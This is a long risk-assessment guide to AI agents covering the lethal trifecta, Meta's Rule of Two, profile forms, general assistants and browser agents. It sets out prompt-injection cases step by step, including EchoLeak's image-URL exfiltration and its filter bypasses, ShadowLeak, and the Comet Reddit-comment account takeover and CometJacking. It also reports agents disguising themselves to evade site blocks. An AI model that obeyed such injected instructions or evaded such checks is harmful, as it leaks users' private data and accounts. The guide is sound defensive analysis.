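An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by having a person check each draft before it is sent.

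The two tests give different results for the invoice agent if the company blocks every route by which data could leave. The agent then no longer has the full trifecta, so a hidden instruction in an invoice cannot make it leak the contents of the mailbox. But the instruction could still make it change another supplier's bank details. The Rule of Two covers this risk because the supplier database is a sensitive system and editing it changes state, so the agent still has all three properties. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider rule for this reason, saying that his own test covers only data theft.

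Meta's rule is also more permissive in some ways. It allows an agent to have all three properties under supervision, whereas Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. It also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

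### What the two tests miss

Willison soon objected to Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe", because this pair can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but an assessor who accepts it can't decide whether an agent has B by looking for confidential files. For example, an agent that posts to a company's public social media account might hold no secrets, but the account would still count as sensitive.

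The rule's exception for supervised agents is only as good as the supervision. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings, and the 97% approval rate in Claude Code suggests that this is common. Meta also says the rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent can satisfy it and still delete the wrong folder.

A note saved in an agent's memory can carry an outsider's instruction into a new session. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because the model's context is empty, but this reasoning fails if the agent then reads such a note. An assessor should count memory as an untrusted input unless something prevents outsiders' text from getting into it.

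A team of agents can break the rule even if every member keeps it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives an example and describes how to find such cases by mapping what each agent can do and how text can pass between them. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state. For instance, one agent might summarise supplier emails and pass the summaries to another that edits bank details. An outsider's instruction may well reach the second agent through a summary, even though that agent never opens the email.

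The rule also does not protect people from other people's agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that the rule places the limit in an agent's own session, under the control of that agent's owner. If the owner ignores the rule, outsiders who deal with the agent get no protection from it.

Both tests might eventually matter less as models improve, and Meta presents its rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. By August 2026 there was some evidence of progress. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an Anthropic employee suggested that the company could have called this defeating the trifecta. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to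 run a second package that steals data. For now it makes sense to record the three properties whichever model an agent uses, because they describe what an attacker could do if an attack succeeded.

### A one-page profile form

The form below combines the entries. The right-hand column shows how an assessor might fill it in for the invoice agent. The details are invented.

| Entry | What to write | Invoice agent |
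|---|---|---|
| Agent and date | Product, mode, version, assessor, date of check | Invoice agent, live version, 5 December 2026 |
| Reads | Everything its credentials can open | Whole shared mailbox, purchase orders, supplier database |
| Changes | Every record, file or setting it can alter | Draft payments, supplier records including bank details |
| Spends | Direct payments, and changes that lead to payments | No direct payments; can redirect one through bank details |
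| Sends | Every way data can leave | Email to any address |
| Identity | Account, other users of it, key expiry | Service account shared with a reporting tool; key never expires |
| Undo | The worst action nobody can reverse, and who would notice the others | Sent emails, and payments already made to a wrong account |
| Designed autonomy | Level, and which actions wait for whom | L4; a clerk must release each payment |
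| Granted autonomy | What users actually do, with evidence | Close to L5; the clerk released all 412 payments last month, usually within five seconds |
| Stop control | Who can stop it, and how quickly | The system administrator, in office hours |
| Channels in | Each source of outside text, and who can write to it | Emails and attachments from anyone; a new email starts the agent |
| Rule of Two | A, B and C, and any supervision | All three; the clerk sees payments but not changes to bank details |
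| Evidence | How the assessor checked each entry | Permission settings, a month of logs, test email from an outside account |

The most important finding is in the Rule of Two entry. A clerk supervises the agent but checks payments rather than changes to bank details. If an attacker changed those details, the payment would still look normal to the clerk.

### Common recording errors

The most common mistake is probably to record what the agent is for instead of what it can access. A reader could recognise the risk of a redirected payment from "can edit every supplier's bank details", but not from "processes invoices". The agent's owner will mostly describe its job in an interview, so it is better for an assessor to look at the permission settings first.

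A permission can also be much broader than it looks. In June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a saved rule that let the agent run a general-purpose program such as Python without asking. Python can run almost any instruction, so Anthropic regards these rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command. Connectors can likewise be broader than they look. Willison describes one for GitHub that had all three parts of the trifecta, because it could read bug reports from strangers, open private code, and publish the results.

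"Internal use only" is a common entry under exposure, but it usually describes who operates the agent, not who can send it input. The invoice agent's users are all employees, yet anyone with an email address can write to it. "Human in the loop" is also vague. An entry about human approval should name the person, the action they approve, and what they see when they approve it.

Assessors also need to distinguish between finding no information about a risk and confirming that the risk is absent. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information about a feature, and "None" only when they had confirmed its absence. If a form leaves both cases blank, readers can mistake an unexamined risk for no risk.

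### Typical profiles by category

This table gives the main entries for a typical member of each category. It shows an assessor what to expect but does not replace inspecting the actual agent. The autonomy levels for general assistants, browser agents and business-process agents follow Staufer and colleagues. The other entries are judgements.

| Category | Reads | Changes, spends or sends | Hardest to undo | Designed autonomy | Outside text arrives through | Rule of Two |
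|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Chats, uploads, connected accounts | Drafts and files; messages if a connector allows | A message sent to the wrong person | L1–L3; higher in agent modes | Search results, shared files, emails | A and B; C with some tools |
| Browser agent | Any page the user can open | Forms, bookings, purchases, posts | A payment or a public post | L4–L5 | Every page it visits | All three when logged in |
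| Coding agent | Code, local files, stored keys | Files, commands, published code | Leaked keys or deleted production data | L2–L4, depending on permission settings | Packages, bug reports, documentation | All three unless isolated |
| Business-process agent | Customer, staff or financial records | Records, replies, sometimes refunds | Errors repeated across many records | L3–L5 once deployed | Forms, emails, tickets | Often all three |
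| Always-on personal agent | Messages, calendar, files, many accounts | Messages, appointments, files, purchases | A private message sent to others | L4–L5 | Anyone who can contact the owner | Nearly always all three |

Approval steps also differ by category. Staufer and colleagues found that coding agents typically asked for approval before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. They found documentation of a sandbox for 9 of the 30 products, mostly coding and browser agents.

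Changing a single setting can change an agent's entry in the last column. A browser agent may lose property B, along with most of what an attacker would want, if it works without any logged-in accounts. A general assistant gains property C if it is allowed to send email without asking.

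## General assistants with tools

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot are hard to profile because their risks depend heavily on what each user connects. An assistant with no connectors and no memory can leak little beyond the current conversation. Once a user links a mailbox and a company drive, the same assistant reads private data alongside messages from strangers.

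### What an assistant can reach

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has wide access by design. It answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). ChatGPT connects to other services through plugins, which are packages of connectors and instructions. Its directory holds more than 1,000 plugins, according to *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), an outsider's reconstruction of how OpenAI's newest agent works.

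Connectors are now available to free users as well as paying customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that since late October 2026, people on every plan have been able to let ChatGPT search their iCloud mail and update their calendar. Free users in the United States can also link their financial accounts. A company that assesses only its own ChatGPT workspace will miss whatever its staff have connected to their personal accounts.

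Some assistants also have a hosted computer. Shlok found that OpenAI gives its most expensive accounts an isolated machine with eight processors and 20 gigabytes of memory, on which the agent can install software, write scripts and keep databases.

Staufer and colleagues rated the main chat assistants, which work in turns, at L1 to L3, but found that a single product can cover almost the whole scale. Ordinary chat is L1, while "deep research", in which the assistant searches many sources and writes a report, is L3 to L5. Users may be able to switch between the two with one menu choice, so a single rating for the whole product is not much use.

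### From ChatGPT Agent to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, an early attempt to combine chat and action, in July 2025. Users picked "agent mode" from a menu and could then move between conversation and action in the same chat (MacRumors, 2025). The agent worked on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a browser and a command line that had limited network access, and it needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Staufer and colleagues rated it L2 to L4.

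The hosted computer protected the user's files, and the approval step protected their money. But these measures would not necessarily stop the agent from leaking data by opening a web address that contains it, since few people would consider opening a page sensitive.

The product did not last. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* put its peak at four million weekly paying users, and said the number fell below one million within months, partly because people didn't know what it was for. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent now opens with a notice that the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026. (Further down, the same page still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available", so an assessor who skims it could end up profiling a product that no longer exists.)

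| | ChatGPT Agent | ChatGPT Work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A message, or a daily, weekly or monthly repeat | A message, a schedule, or an event such as a new email |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's hosted computer | OpenAI's hosted computer or, in the desktop app, the user's own |
| Memory | Disabled at launch | A profile of the user and summaries of recent tasks |
| Website logins | Stay open between sessions | Stay open between tasks |
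| Approval | User confirms high-impact actions | User confirms payments, bookings and similar commitments |
| Company accounts | Off by default for Enterprise | On by default for the standard role in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces |

The new triggers matter most for autonomy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that a new Gmail message or a post in a Slack channel can start a task, although Enterprise administrators must first allow this. The Index project has not rated ChatGPT Work, which came out after the project's cutoff. A task that the user watches is probably L3 or L4, while one that starts when an email arrives and finishes without any input from the user is close to L5.

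For the approval row, an assessor should also find out whether the company has switched on a model that checks actions in addition to a person or instead of one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents "auto-review", in which a model checks important actions before they happen, as an extra layer of protection. In OpenAI's coding agent, however, auto-review can approve actions that would otherwise wait for the user, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Replacing a person's check with a model's may be better or worse, but it does not add a control.

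The product also changes faster than its documentation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a page for website owners, describes a browser that cannot sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. But Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August. A risk assessment that relied on OpenAI's page to determine the agent's access would omit every account its user has logged into.

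### How an answer can carry data out

The typical failure of a general assistant starts with a harmless request. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. While looking at restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another site. The agent leaks the code by visiting a website, a risk it shares with browser agents.

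A chat assistant can also leak data through its answer, without visiting any website. When an answer includes a picture, the chat app requests it from the web address the model wrote. If an attacker gets the model to put a private detail in an address on the attacker's server, the app sends that detail to the server when it tries to load the picture. An assessor who only checks the assistant's tools for ways to send data would miss this, because the model only has to write text.

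EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. Researchers at the security company Aim found it, and Ravia's article is their account. In general terms, the attack went as follows:

1. An outsider emails an employee a message that looks like routine office guidance but contains instructions for the assistant.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the outsider's email along with internal files.
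3. The model follows the instructions and writes the most sensitive details in its context into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image, and the details reach the attacker.

Microsoft had defences against each part of the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the app could load images only from approved sites. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past all three. The email read like a request to its human recipient, so the classifier missed it. The filter did not recognise one way of writing a link. A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses for anyone. Claude Cowork's list of approved domains had much the same weakness.

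Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email, so its developers had already removed the most obvious way for data to leave. But a chat assistant's app can also send data out when it loads content to display an answer, so the "Sends" entry on the profile form should include whatever the app loads at that point.

### What EchoLeak showed

The researchers leaked data from a real product in their own tests. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May, before anyone published the details in June. Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that lists "Exploitation: none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind,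 but by "real-world" they mean that the product was real, not that a criminal stole anything.

It is less clear how reassuring this is. The researchers' email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Customers would have had little chance of noticing an attack, but Microsoft was better placed to look because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services.

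*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both treated it as needing no action from the victim. The employee did not have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email. The attacker could make this more likely by covering many office topics in one long email.

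According to Ravia, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress this, but the claim seems right about the leak itself. A customer could still have limited the damage by tightening file permissions beforehand, because Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. A company that had done so stood to lose less than one where every employee could open the salary folder.

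Reddy and Gujral would go further and separate outside emails from internal documents in the text the model receives. They mention that Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to exclude outside messages in some contexts. Excluding these messages means the assistant misses some useful information, which is a problem for anyone whose work comes from customers. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the company's general approach, which combines detection, consent steps and software that blocks known ways of leaking data but not undiscovered ones.

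Willison (2025), in a post on EchoLeak, said he had already seen this kind of leak in a dozen products. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode, a crafted email made the assistant search the user's Gmail and visit an address containing what it found. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen no sign of it.

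### Connectors and memory

A single connector can supply two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta. A mailbox, for example, contains private data, and anyone can write to it. The same is true of a shared drive with files from customers or a chat workspace with guests. The number of connectors is therefore a poor measure of risk, because a mailbox adds most of what an attacker needs while a folder of the company's own price lists adds very little.

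Memory gives an assistant private data that a list of its connectors would not show. Ravia writes that EchoLeak could have exposed anything in the model's context, including the entire chat history. Shlok writes that ChatGPT Work starts each task with a running profile of the user and a short summary of recent tasks, and can search old conversations when it needs more. An employee who once asked for advice about a medical condition might later ask the assistant to compare hotels. The assistant doesn't need the medical conversation for that task, but it may be able to retrieve it while reading pages written by strangers. Ordinary chat can also leak private data. Willison discussed a 2026 case in which Ayush Paul found a gap in the web-fetching tool of the regular Claude chat and tricked Claude into leaking private information.

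The opposite risk is that an outsider's instruction gets into the agent's memory and affects later tasks. According to Shlok, OpenAI's design limits this risk. The agent can read the user's profile but cannot edit it, and it cannot write notes that other tasks load automatically. However, it can find and change other tasks' working files if explicitly told to. It is unclear whether an instruction planted by an outsider would be enough to make it do so.

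Saved logins, much like memory, carry over from one task to another. ChatGPT Work's browser keeps its sessions separate from those on the user's device. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a login persists for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Shlok signed in to Google in one task and found that a new task was already signed in. Scheduled tasks can use the browser too, so someone who logs in to a supplier's website for a single errand may also have given a weekly task access to that account.

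### Misuse by the user

Shlok estimates that about a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them tried to use it to cause harm, that would be 1,000 people a week. Developers respond mainly by training their models to refuse harmful requests, and general assistants appear to have the best-documented refusals of any category. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Agent follows its usage rules, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

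Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 44% of the safety entries on chat products, compared with 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents. Only three of the 30 products, including ChatGPT and Claude, had documented testing by outsiders. These findings are about disclosure and don't measure how well the refusals work.

Refusals are also poorly suited to preventing the misuse that employers usually worry about. A model can recognise a request for help with a bomb from the request itself. But when an employee asks for a table of colleagues' home addresses from a folder they can open, the model can't tell from the request whether it is misuse, because someone in payroll might ask for the same table every month. Permissions on the folder would prevent this misuse much more reliably than the model's training.

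Much misuse is careless. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Agent advised against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything", which leave the agent to decide what "handle" means. Employers also set rules. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a page for staff and students at the Californian university, bars the use of the agent with data in Levels 1 and 2 of the university's classification. People may not follow this rule, just as a model may not follow an instruction, so the university would need to keep the relevant connectors switched off to enforce it.

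After an incident, an investigator needs to know what the agent did as well as what the user typed. ChatGPT Agent's compliance logs recorded the conversation but not individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. OpenAI says the equivalent logs for ChatGPT Work cover both. The log of a real task is worth checking for actions, since a request like "tidy up the shared drive" does not show which files the agent deleted.

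### What to ask first

An assessor should first establish which connectors are on, using the administrator's settings and a few users' own screens. Lists of connectors go out of date quickly, and a review of old connectors does not cover their replacements. In October 2026, OpenAI retired the connectors that copied company data into ChatGPT under an administrator's control, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* direct customers to apps that read Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams in real time.

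The assessor should next examine memory by asking what the assistant loads at the start of a task, whether it can search past chats, and which websites it is still logged in to. A simple check is to mention a harmless invented fact in one conversation, then ask about it in a new task. If the assistant recalls the fact, it could also recall a real secret. A failure to recall it is weaker evidence, because the product may update its memory later.

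Assessors will find it hardest to establish whether users can tell when an assistant has moved from answering to acting. Staufer and colleagues raised this problem with ChatGPT Agent, even though its users had to choose agent mode. ChatGPT still has a switch between Chat and Work, but the switch no longer cleanly separates answering from acting, because Chat can update a calendar through a plugin and, in Work, ChatGPT decides for itself whether a task needs the browser. Willison (2026), who follows these products closely, called Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful", and an ordinary office worker is unlikely to find it clearer. Shlok reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman has confirmed a plan to merge Chat and Work by the end of 2026, which would remove the switch.

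An assessor can test whether employees know when the assistant will act, using a handful of employees and ten typical requests. Before each request, the employee predicts whether the assistant will only answer or will also change something, and the assessor compares the predictions with the log. If employees often guess wrong, the company should not count their attention as a safeguard, and the software should require approval before any consequential action.

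## Browser and computer-use agents

Users of a browser agent can usually expect it to act, which removes one problem with general assistants, but it is harder to say where it could act. A browser agent clicks and types as a person would, so it doesn't need a connector to use a service. It can use any site that opens in a browser, including sites whose owners don't know about the agent and might object to it.

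### How the agent sees and acts

The harness has to convert each page into input the model can process. Some harnesses send the page's text with a numbered list of its links, buttons and form fields. Others send a screenshot, and some send both. The model then outputs an action, such as clicking item 14, typing "London" into a search box, or clicking a point on the screen. The harness carries out the action, waits for the page to change, and sends the model the new page. Booking a flight might take dozens of these rounds.

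The way an agent reads a page affects what an attacker can hide in it. The page's text can include white text on a white background, comments in the code and other material that never appears on the screen. A screenshot leaves most of that out, but the model may still be able to read lettering too faint for a person to notice.

Part of the agent's loop may also run on the vendor's servers. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent. According to a court description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the agent takes screenshots on the user's machine, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site. If the user asks it to find a charge on a bank statement, a picture of the statement presumably goes to Perplexity. An assessor should therefore list the vendor's servers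 among the places data can go even without an attack.

A computer-use agent applies the same loop to a whole desktop or phone. Staufer and colleagues put these agents in the same category as browser agents, which makes sense because both see and act in the same way. But computer-use agents can have much wider access. An agent that controls the screen can open a spreadsheet, a chat program or a password manager as easily as a web page, unless the operating system prevents it.

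### Why an open login gives the agent the user's rights

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the logged-in user, so an agent working in the same browser can read, change, buy and send whatever the user could on that site without needing the password.

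A browser agent that uses an employee's login cookie usually gets all of the employee's rights on that site. If it opens the company's payroll site to check one payslip, it can also change the bank account that receives the employee's salary. Connectors, by contrast, usually have a permission screen where an administrator might allow an agent to read a calendar but not edit it.

The "Reads" and "Changes" entries on the profile form are therefore hard to complete for a browser agent. The best available list is the set of sites where its browser is logged in, which grows whenever the user logs in somewhere new. An assessor can check access by opening the agent's browser and visiting the sites where misuse would do the most harm, such as email, banking, payroll and the company's administration pages. If a site opens without a password prompt, the agent has access to it.

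### Why the separation between websites doesn't help

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site's page from reading pages from another site. A malicious recipe blog, for example, can't read the email open in another tab. Sites can relax this rule for other sites they name through cross-origin resource sharing.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe both protections as "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions from a web page. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building an agent, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting a competitor. Suppose an agent summarises the recipe blog and then opens the user's email. The blog's text enters the model's context, the model outputs a command to open the mailbox, and the browser carries out the command as it would a user's click, without any script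 crossing from one site to the other.

The same-origin policy allows people to copy text from one browser tab to another because a person decides what to copy. An agent can also copy text between tabs, but any page it has read can influence what it copies and where it pastes it. A weakness in one site's comment section can therefore affect an account on a different site, even if that site has excellent security.

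### How far the user can intervene

Staufer and colleagues rate the five browser agents in their survey at L4 to L5. For two of them, Comet and Browser Use, they found no way for the user to take part between sending a request and getting the result. Five other products among the 30 surveyed, including Opera Neon and the since-withdrawn ChatGPT Atlas, offer a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions as they happen.

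Several browser agents ask for approval only before logins and payments, which leaves many other harmful actions unchecked. Without asking, such an agent could copy a confidential email from an account that is already logged in and paste it into a public comment. It could also delete a calendar, cancel a hotel booking or send a rude reply to a customer. An assessor who sees "asks before sensitive actions" in a product's documentation should find out which actions count as sensitive and then test a few that probably don't.

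The stop button is also worth testing during a real task, because web actions can finish in a second or two, and stopping the agent can't recall a form it has already submitted.

### The Comet vulnerabilities

Brave's researchers found the best-known browser agent vulnerability in July 2025, while comparing their own design with other products. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib built a demonstration around this flaw:

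1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit, with instructions behind a spoiler tag that hides the text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A Comet user opens the page and clicks the button to summarise it. The user does nothing more after this.
3. The agent follows the comment, opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address.
4. It goes to a version of Perplexity's web address with an extra dot at the end and starts to log in with that email address. The browser treats this version as a separate site, so the existing login doesn't apply and Perplexity emails a one-time code.
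5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
6. It replies to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code, which let the attacker take over the Perplexity account.

Summarizing a Reddit page requires access to only one public page. Comet's agent could also use the user's email and post in their name, and the attack depended on both. An approval step for logins might have interrupted step 4, but it would not have stopped a simpler version that used the comment to request the newest email in the inbox.

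Perplexity responded quickly, but its fixes were incomplete. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and two days later Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix. Brave retested the next day and found that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave published the details on 20 August. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Brave's update to the post doesn't mention a final fix.

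This history shows why a vendor's claim to have "patched" a prompt injection can mislead. Programmers can often show that an ordinary bug's faulty step no longer occurs, but a fix for a prompt injection may stop only the wording that the researchers used. An assessor should ask whether the vendor retested with new variants of the attack, and when.

A second group of attacks on Comet put the instructions in a link. Staufer and colleagues record that these attacks extracted data from services connected to the browser. A web address can carry a query for the page it opens, and Comet treated the query in these links as a request to its agent. In the version that the security company LayerX called CometJacking, the victim only had to click a link whose query told the agent to collect data from their connected email and calendar, disguise it with a simple encoding, and send it to the attacker's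 server. LayerX said that Perplexity saw no security impact and rejected its report.

CometJacking needs a different defence from the Reddit attack. Even a model that perfectly separated web pages from user requests would have failed to stop it, because the attacker's text arrived labelled as the user's request. The browser could prevent the attack by showing the query and waiting for the user to confirm it. When listing channels on the profile form, an assessor should include links that open the agent, which are easy to overlook.

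Chaikin and Sahib suggested four defences for browser agents. The browser should separate the user's request from page content, check each proposed action against the request, require the user's confirmation for sensitive steps such as sending email, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Separating the request from page content helps, but for the reasons given earlier it isn't a hard boundary. Keeping the two kinds of browsing apart depends least on the model. If the agent works in its own browser profile with no open logins, the Reddit comment can still fool it, but it can't read the user's email.

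Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet as of the end of 2025, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection. They also found no documented sandbox or other form of containment. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the whole industry, not just Comet, to be at severe risk, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. Researchers found similar vulnerabilities in Opera Neon. Vendors have since claimed large improvements, which can be judged against the attack tests discussed later.

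### Agents that look like human visitors

Browser agents can also harm people who never chose to use one, such as website owners. An owner pays for the computers that serve the site's pages, may earn money by showing advertisements to human visitors, and has to deal with whatever the agent submits.

Website owners have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to state which pages automated programs may visit. It works only if the program's developer chooses to follow it. The file was designed for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for uses such as search engines, so it fits poorly with an agent that opens one page at a user's request.

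Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of six of the 30 products say their crawlers respect robots.txt, while agents that carry out tasks for a user often ignore it. For 16 products, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, or how the product accesses the web. Browser Use's developer advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

A site can block an agent only if it can recognise it. Each request to a website normally includes a user-agent string, a short line of text naming the program that sent it. Seven of the 30 products use stable strings and publish the network addresses their requests come from. Six use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local network addresses, so their requests look like an ordinary person's. An assessor can check which string and address an agent uses by sending it to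 a page on the company's own website and reading the server's log.

Perplexity defends agents that ignore robots.txt by arguing that they "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. The argument is fairly persuasive for a single errand. A person may ask a colleague to look up a train time, and it is not obvious that software should need the railway's permission to do the same. An ordinary browser already fetches pages for a person.

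The comparison with a human assistant is weaker in other cases. A human assistant opens a few pages at a time, can say who they are when asked, and would not normally obey a stranger's comment asking for their employer's email. According to Staufer and colleagues, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers with generic signatures to evade blocks. If those crawlers were collecting pages that no user had requested, the argument about human assistants would not apply to them.

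### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over whose permission an agent needs reached an appeals court in 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says the two companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

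Amazon sued over Comet in November 2025, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. Amazon also complained that Comet violated its terms of service, made shopping on its site worse and created privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

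The central legal question was whose permission counts when an agent opens a customer's password-protected account. On 9 March 2026 the trial court temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.

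The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity probably doesn't "access" Amazon's computers under the law, because the user accesses them using Perplexity's tool. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how this law applies to AI agents. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation.

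Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands. The lawsuit continues in the trial court because the appeal concerned only the temporary ban.

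Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principle about agentic AI or about liability under other laws. A claim that an agent's user broke a contract with the site, for example, raises a different question from a claim of unauthorised access. The court was also predicting who would win, which is a weaker finding than a final judgment. Rijo (2026) therefore exaggerates the ruling in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, which tells retailers and publishers that they now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

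This reasoning may be uncomfortable for companies that use browser agents, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, a site owner with a complaint might have more reason to pursue the user or the employer who told them to run the agent. The court did not decide this, and a company that plans to run agents on other people's sites at scale should ask a lawyer. An assessor can at least record which sites the agent will use regularly and whether their terms prohibit automated access.

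### Signed requests

A user-agent string is weak evidence of what sent a request because any program can send any string. An agent can copy Chrome's string, and an attacker's program can copy a well-behaved agent's. Cryptographic signing fixes the second problem. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Each request the agent sends is signed with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. The HTTP Message Signatures standard specifies how to do this.

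Among 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. OpenAI has since replaced it, so an assessor should check whether the current product also signs them. Signatures let website owners set more precise rules for agents. For example, a shop could let a signed agent browse but not buy, or limit how many pages it opens. The shop could also contact the agent's developer after an incident.

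Signing can't make an agent identify itself if its developer doesn't want it to. Perplexity declined to identify Comet in its user-agent string because Amazon could have used that to block it, and a signature would make blocking easier. Developers are more likely to sign if sites give signed agents better access or block unsigned traffic that looks automated. Such blocking would also block some people with unusual browsers.

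A valid signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not that the user wanted it. In Brave's attack, the reply on Reddit would have carried a valid signature.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do by mistake anything it can do on a website for an attacker. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. These occurred during evaluations and Anthropic's own use of Claude, not in customers' products. Some involved tools other than a browser, but any agent on the open web could make the same mistakes.

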